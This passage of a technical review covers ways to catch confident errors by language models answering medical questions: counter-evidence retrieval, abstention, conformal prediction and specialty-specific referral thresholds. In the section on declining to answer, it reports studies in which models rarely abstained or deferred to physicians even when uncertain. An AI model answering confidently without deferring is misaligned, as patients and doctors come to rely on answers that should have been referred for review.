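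A system that searches only when entropy is high will miss confident errors. In the hospital example, searching only for the 300 high-entropy answers might correct all 75 errors among them, but the system would never look up the other 25. Das and Roy report a similar problem on questions that require linking two facts. Their controller retrieved the necessary context 68% of the time, compared with 88% for a system that always searched, and they attribute the difference to "false confidence" in long chains of reasoning.

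The system that Wang and colleagues studied has the same flaw. It searches only when its eight samples disagree, so it looked up nothing for its 100 unanimous errors on MedQA. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) notes that errors caused by false stored knowledge usually have low uncertainty. It recommends retrieval as a remedy, but this only works if the search doesn't depend on high uncertainty.

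Wang and colleagues search for evidence against unanimous answers. The model writes two to four queries that could challenge its answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers eight more times, with instructions to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. On MedQA, this overturned 14% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Control tests suggest that the content of the documents was responsible, because the instructions alone overturned nothing and unrelated documents overturned only 1% of the wrong answers.

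These percentages correspond to 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. Replacing the overturned answers automatically would have lowered accuracy, so the test is useful only as a warning. It also failed to overturn 86 of the 100 errors. The share of the eight new answers that kept the original choice had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for entropy. Adding a measure of whether the eight original explanations supported one another raised this to 0.685, and adding the probability of the original text raised it to 0.73. The search for counter-evidence took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 for producing the original answers.

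### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold doubtful answers and refer the question to a doctor. Models rarely do this well on their own. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models graded answers to medical questions and could decline to grade. The physicians declined more often on harder questions, but the two models whose grades were closest to theirs never declined. A model can therefore agree with doctors most of the time and still fail to defer to them when it should.

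Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, measured models' uncertainty with conformal prediction, which produces a set of options that should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. They chose 90% and used 30% of their medical exam questions for calibration. Suppose the model gave the right option a probability of at least 0.08 on 90% of the calibration questions. For a new question, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.08. If the options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two and the system could refer the question. If a wrong option has a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that option and the system accepts it, so this method misses the same errors as entropy. Like good overall calibration, the 90% is also an average over all questions, so the figure for rare diseases can be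 much lower.

Machcha and colleagues found that even accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding an option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention much more than deleting key details from the question did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Hospitals should therefore give the model an option to abstain, but they can't assume the model will use it when information is missing.

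### Setting the threshold for each specialty

A system that refers doubtful answers needs a cut-off, but a cut-off that works for one kind of question can fail for another. With the medical probes, one model's best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. When Wang and colleagues pooled unanimous answers from MedQA with those from a second medical exam set, where errors were more common, they found that no single cut-off could guarantee an acceptable error rate.

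They therefore set cut-offs separately for each set of questions. For each possible cut-off, they counted the n calibration answers that would pass and the E errors among them. They then calculated how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were α, the highest rate the hospital will accept:

p = Pr[Binomial(n, α) ≤ E]

A cut-off qualifies if p is at most 0.00125. This limit keeps the overall chance of approving a bad cut-off below 5%, even though the procedure tests 40 of them. For example, if α is 15% and 200 answers pass, the cut-off qualifies only if at most 15 of them (7.5%) are wrong.

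The resulting rule let through 55% of MedQA's unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. The error rate among all unanimous answers was 13.4%, so a doctor reviewing the withheld answers would find only about 19% of them wrong. The 15% target is also easy to meet, because the error rate is already below it without any filter. With more calibration questions, the rule could meet a 10% target, but it then let through only 22% of the unanimous answers.

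This approach needs a lot of data from the specialty in question. Under the same limit, even if every passing calibration answer is correct, a hospital needs at least 42 of them for a 15% target and 131 for a 5% target. If it tests a single cut-off chosen in advance, 59 could be enough for the 5% target. Clinics for rare diseases may take years to collect that many questions with confirmed answers. Adding questions from other specialties would provide enough data, but the guarantee would then apply only to the mixture as a whole.

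Referral helps only if the doctor catches the error. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians who saw wrong suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, despite having been trained to use AI. Doctors might do better if they made a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer. Wang and colleagues propose sending the doctor the documents that cast doubt on the answer, but haven't tested whether doctors find this useful.

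### Tests on rare medical knowledge

Only one of these studies compared rare diseases with common ones.

| Method | Questions in the tests | Rare compared with common? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier on another model's activity (Tan and colleagues) | Trivia and school science | No |
| Another model's perplexity (Gorbett and Jana) | Trivia, school mathematics and MMLU, which includes some medicine | No |
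| Medical probes (Mishra and colleagues) | Medical exams and patients' questions | Yes |
| Retrieval (*Fact or Guesswork?*) | Medical facts, some with rare terms | No |
| Retrieval (Ozaki and colleagues) | Medical exams and biomedical research questions | No |
| Search triggered by uncertainty (Das and Roy) | Programming, Wikipedia questions and small talk | No |
| Search for counter-evidence (Wang and colleagues) | Medical exams | No |
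| Conformal prediction (Machcha and colleagues) | Medical exams | No |

Mishra and colleagues' probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and writing style, and clearly better in four. For Qwen2.5-7B with patient-style questions, the AUROC was 0.88 for rare diseases and 0.75 for common ones. The researchers suggest that the distinctive vocabulary of rare diseases makes right and wrong answers easier to separate.

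This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The researchers identified rare diseases by searching for keywords, which misses cases that describe a disease without naming it. A model is most likely to choose a common disease instead in those cases. The wrong answers were also taken from the exam's options, so they may not be errors the model would have made itself.
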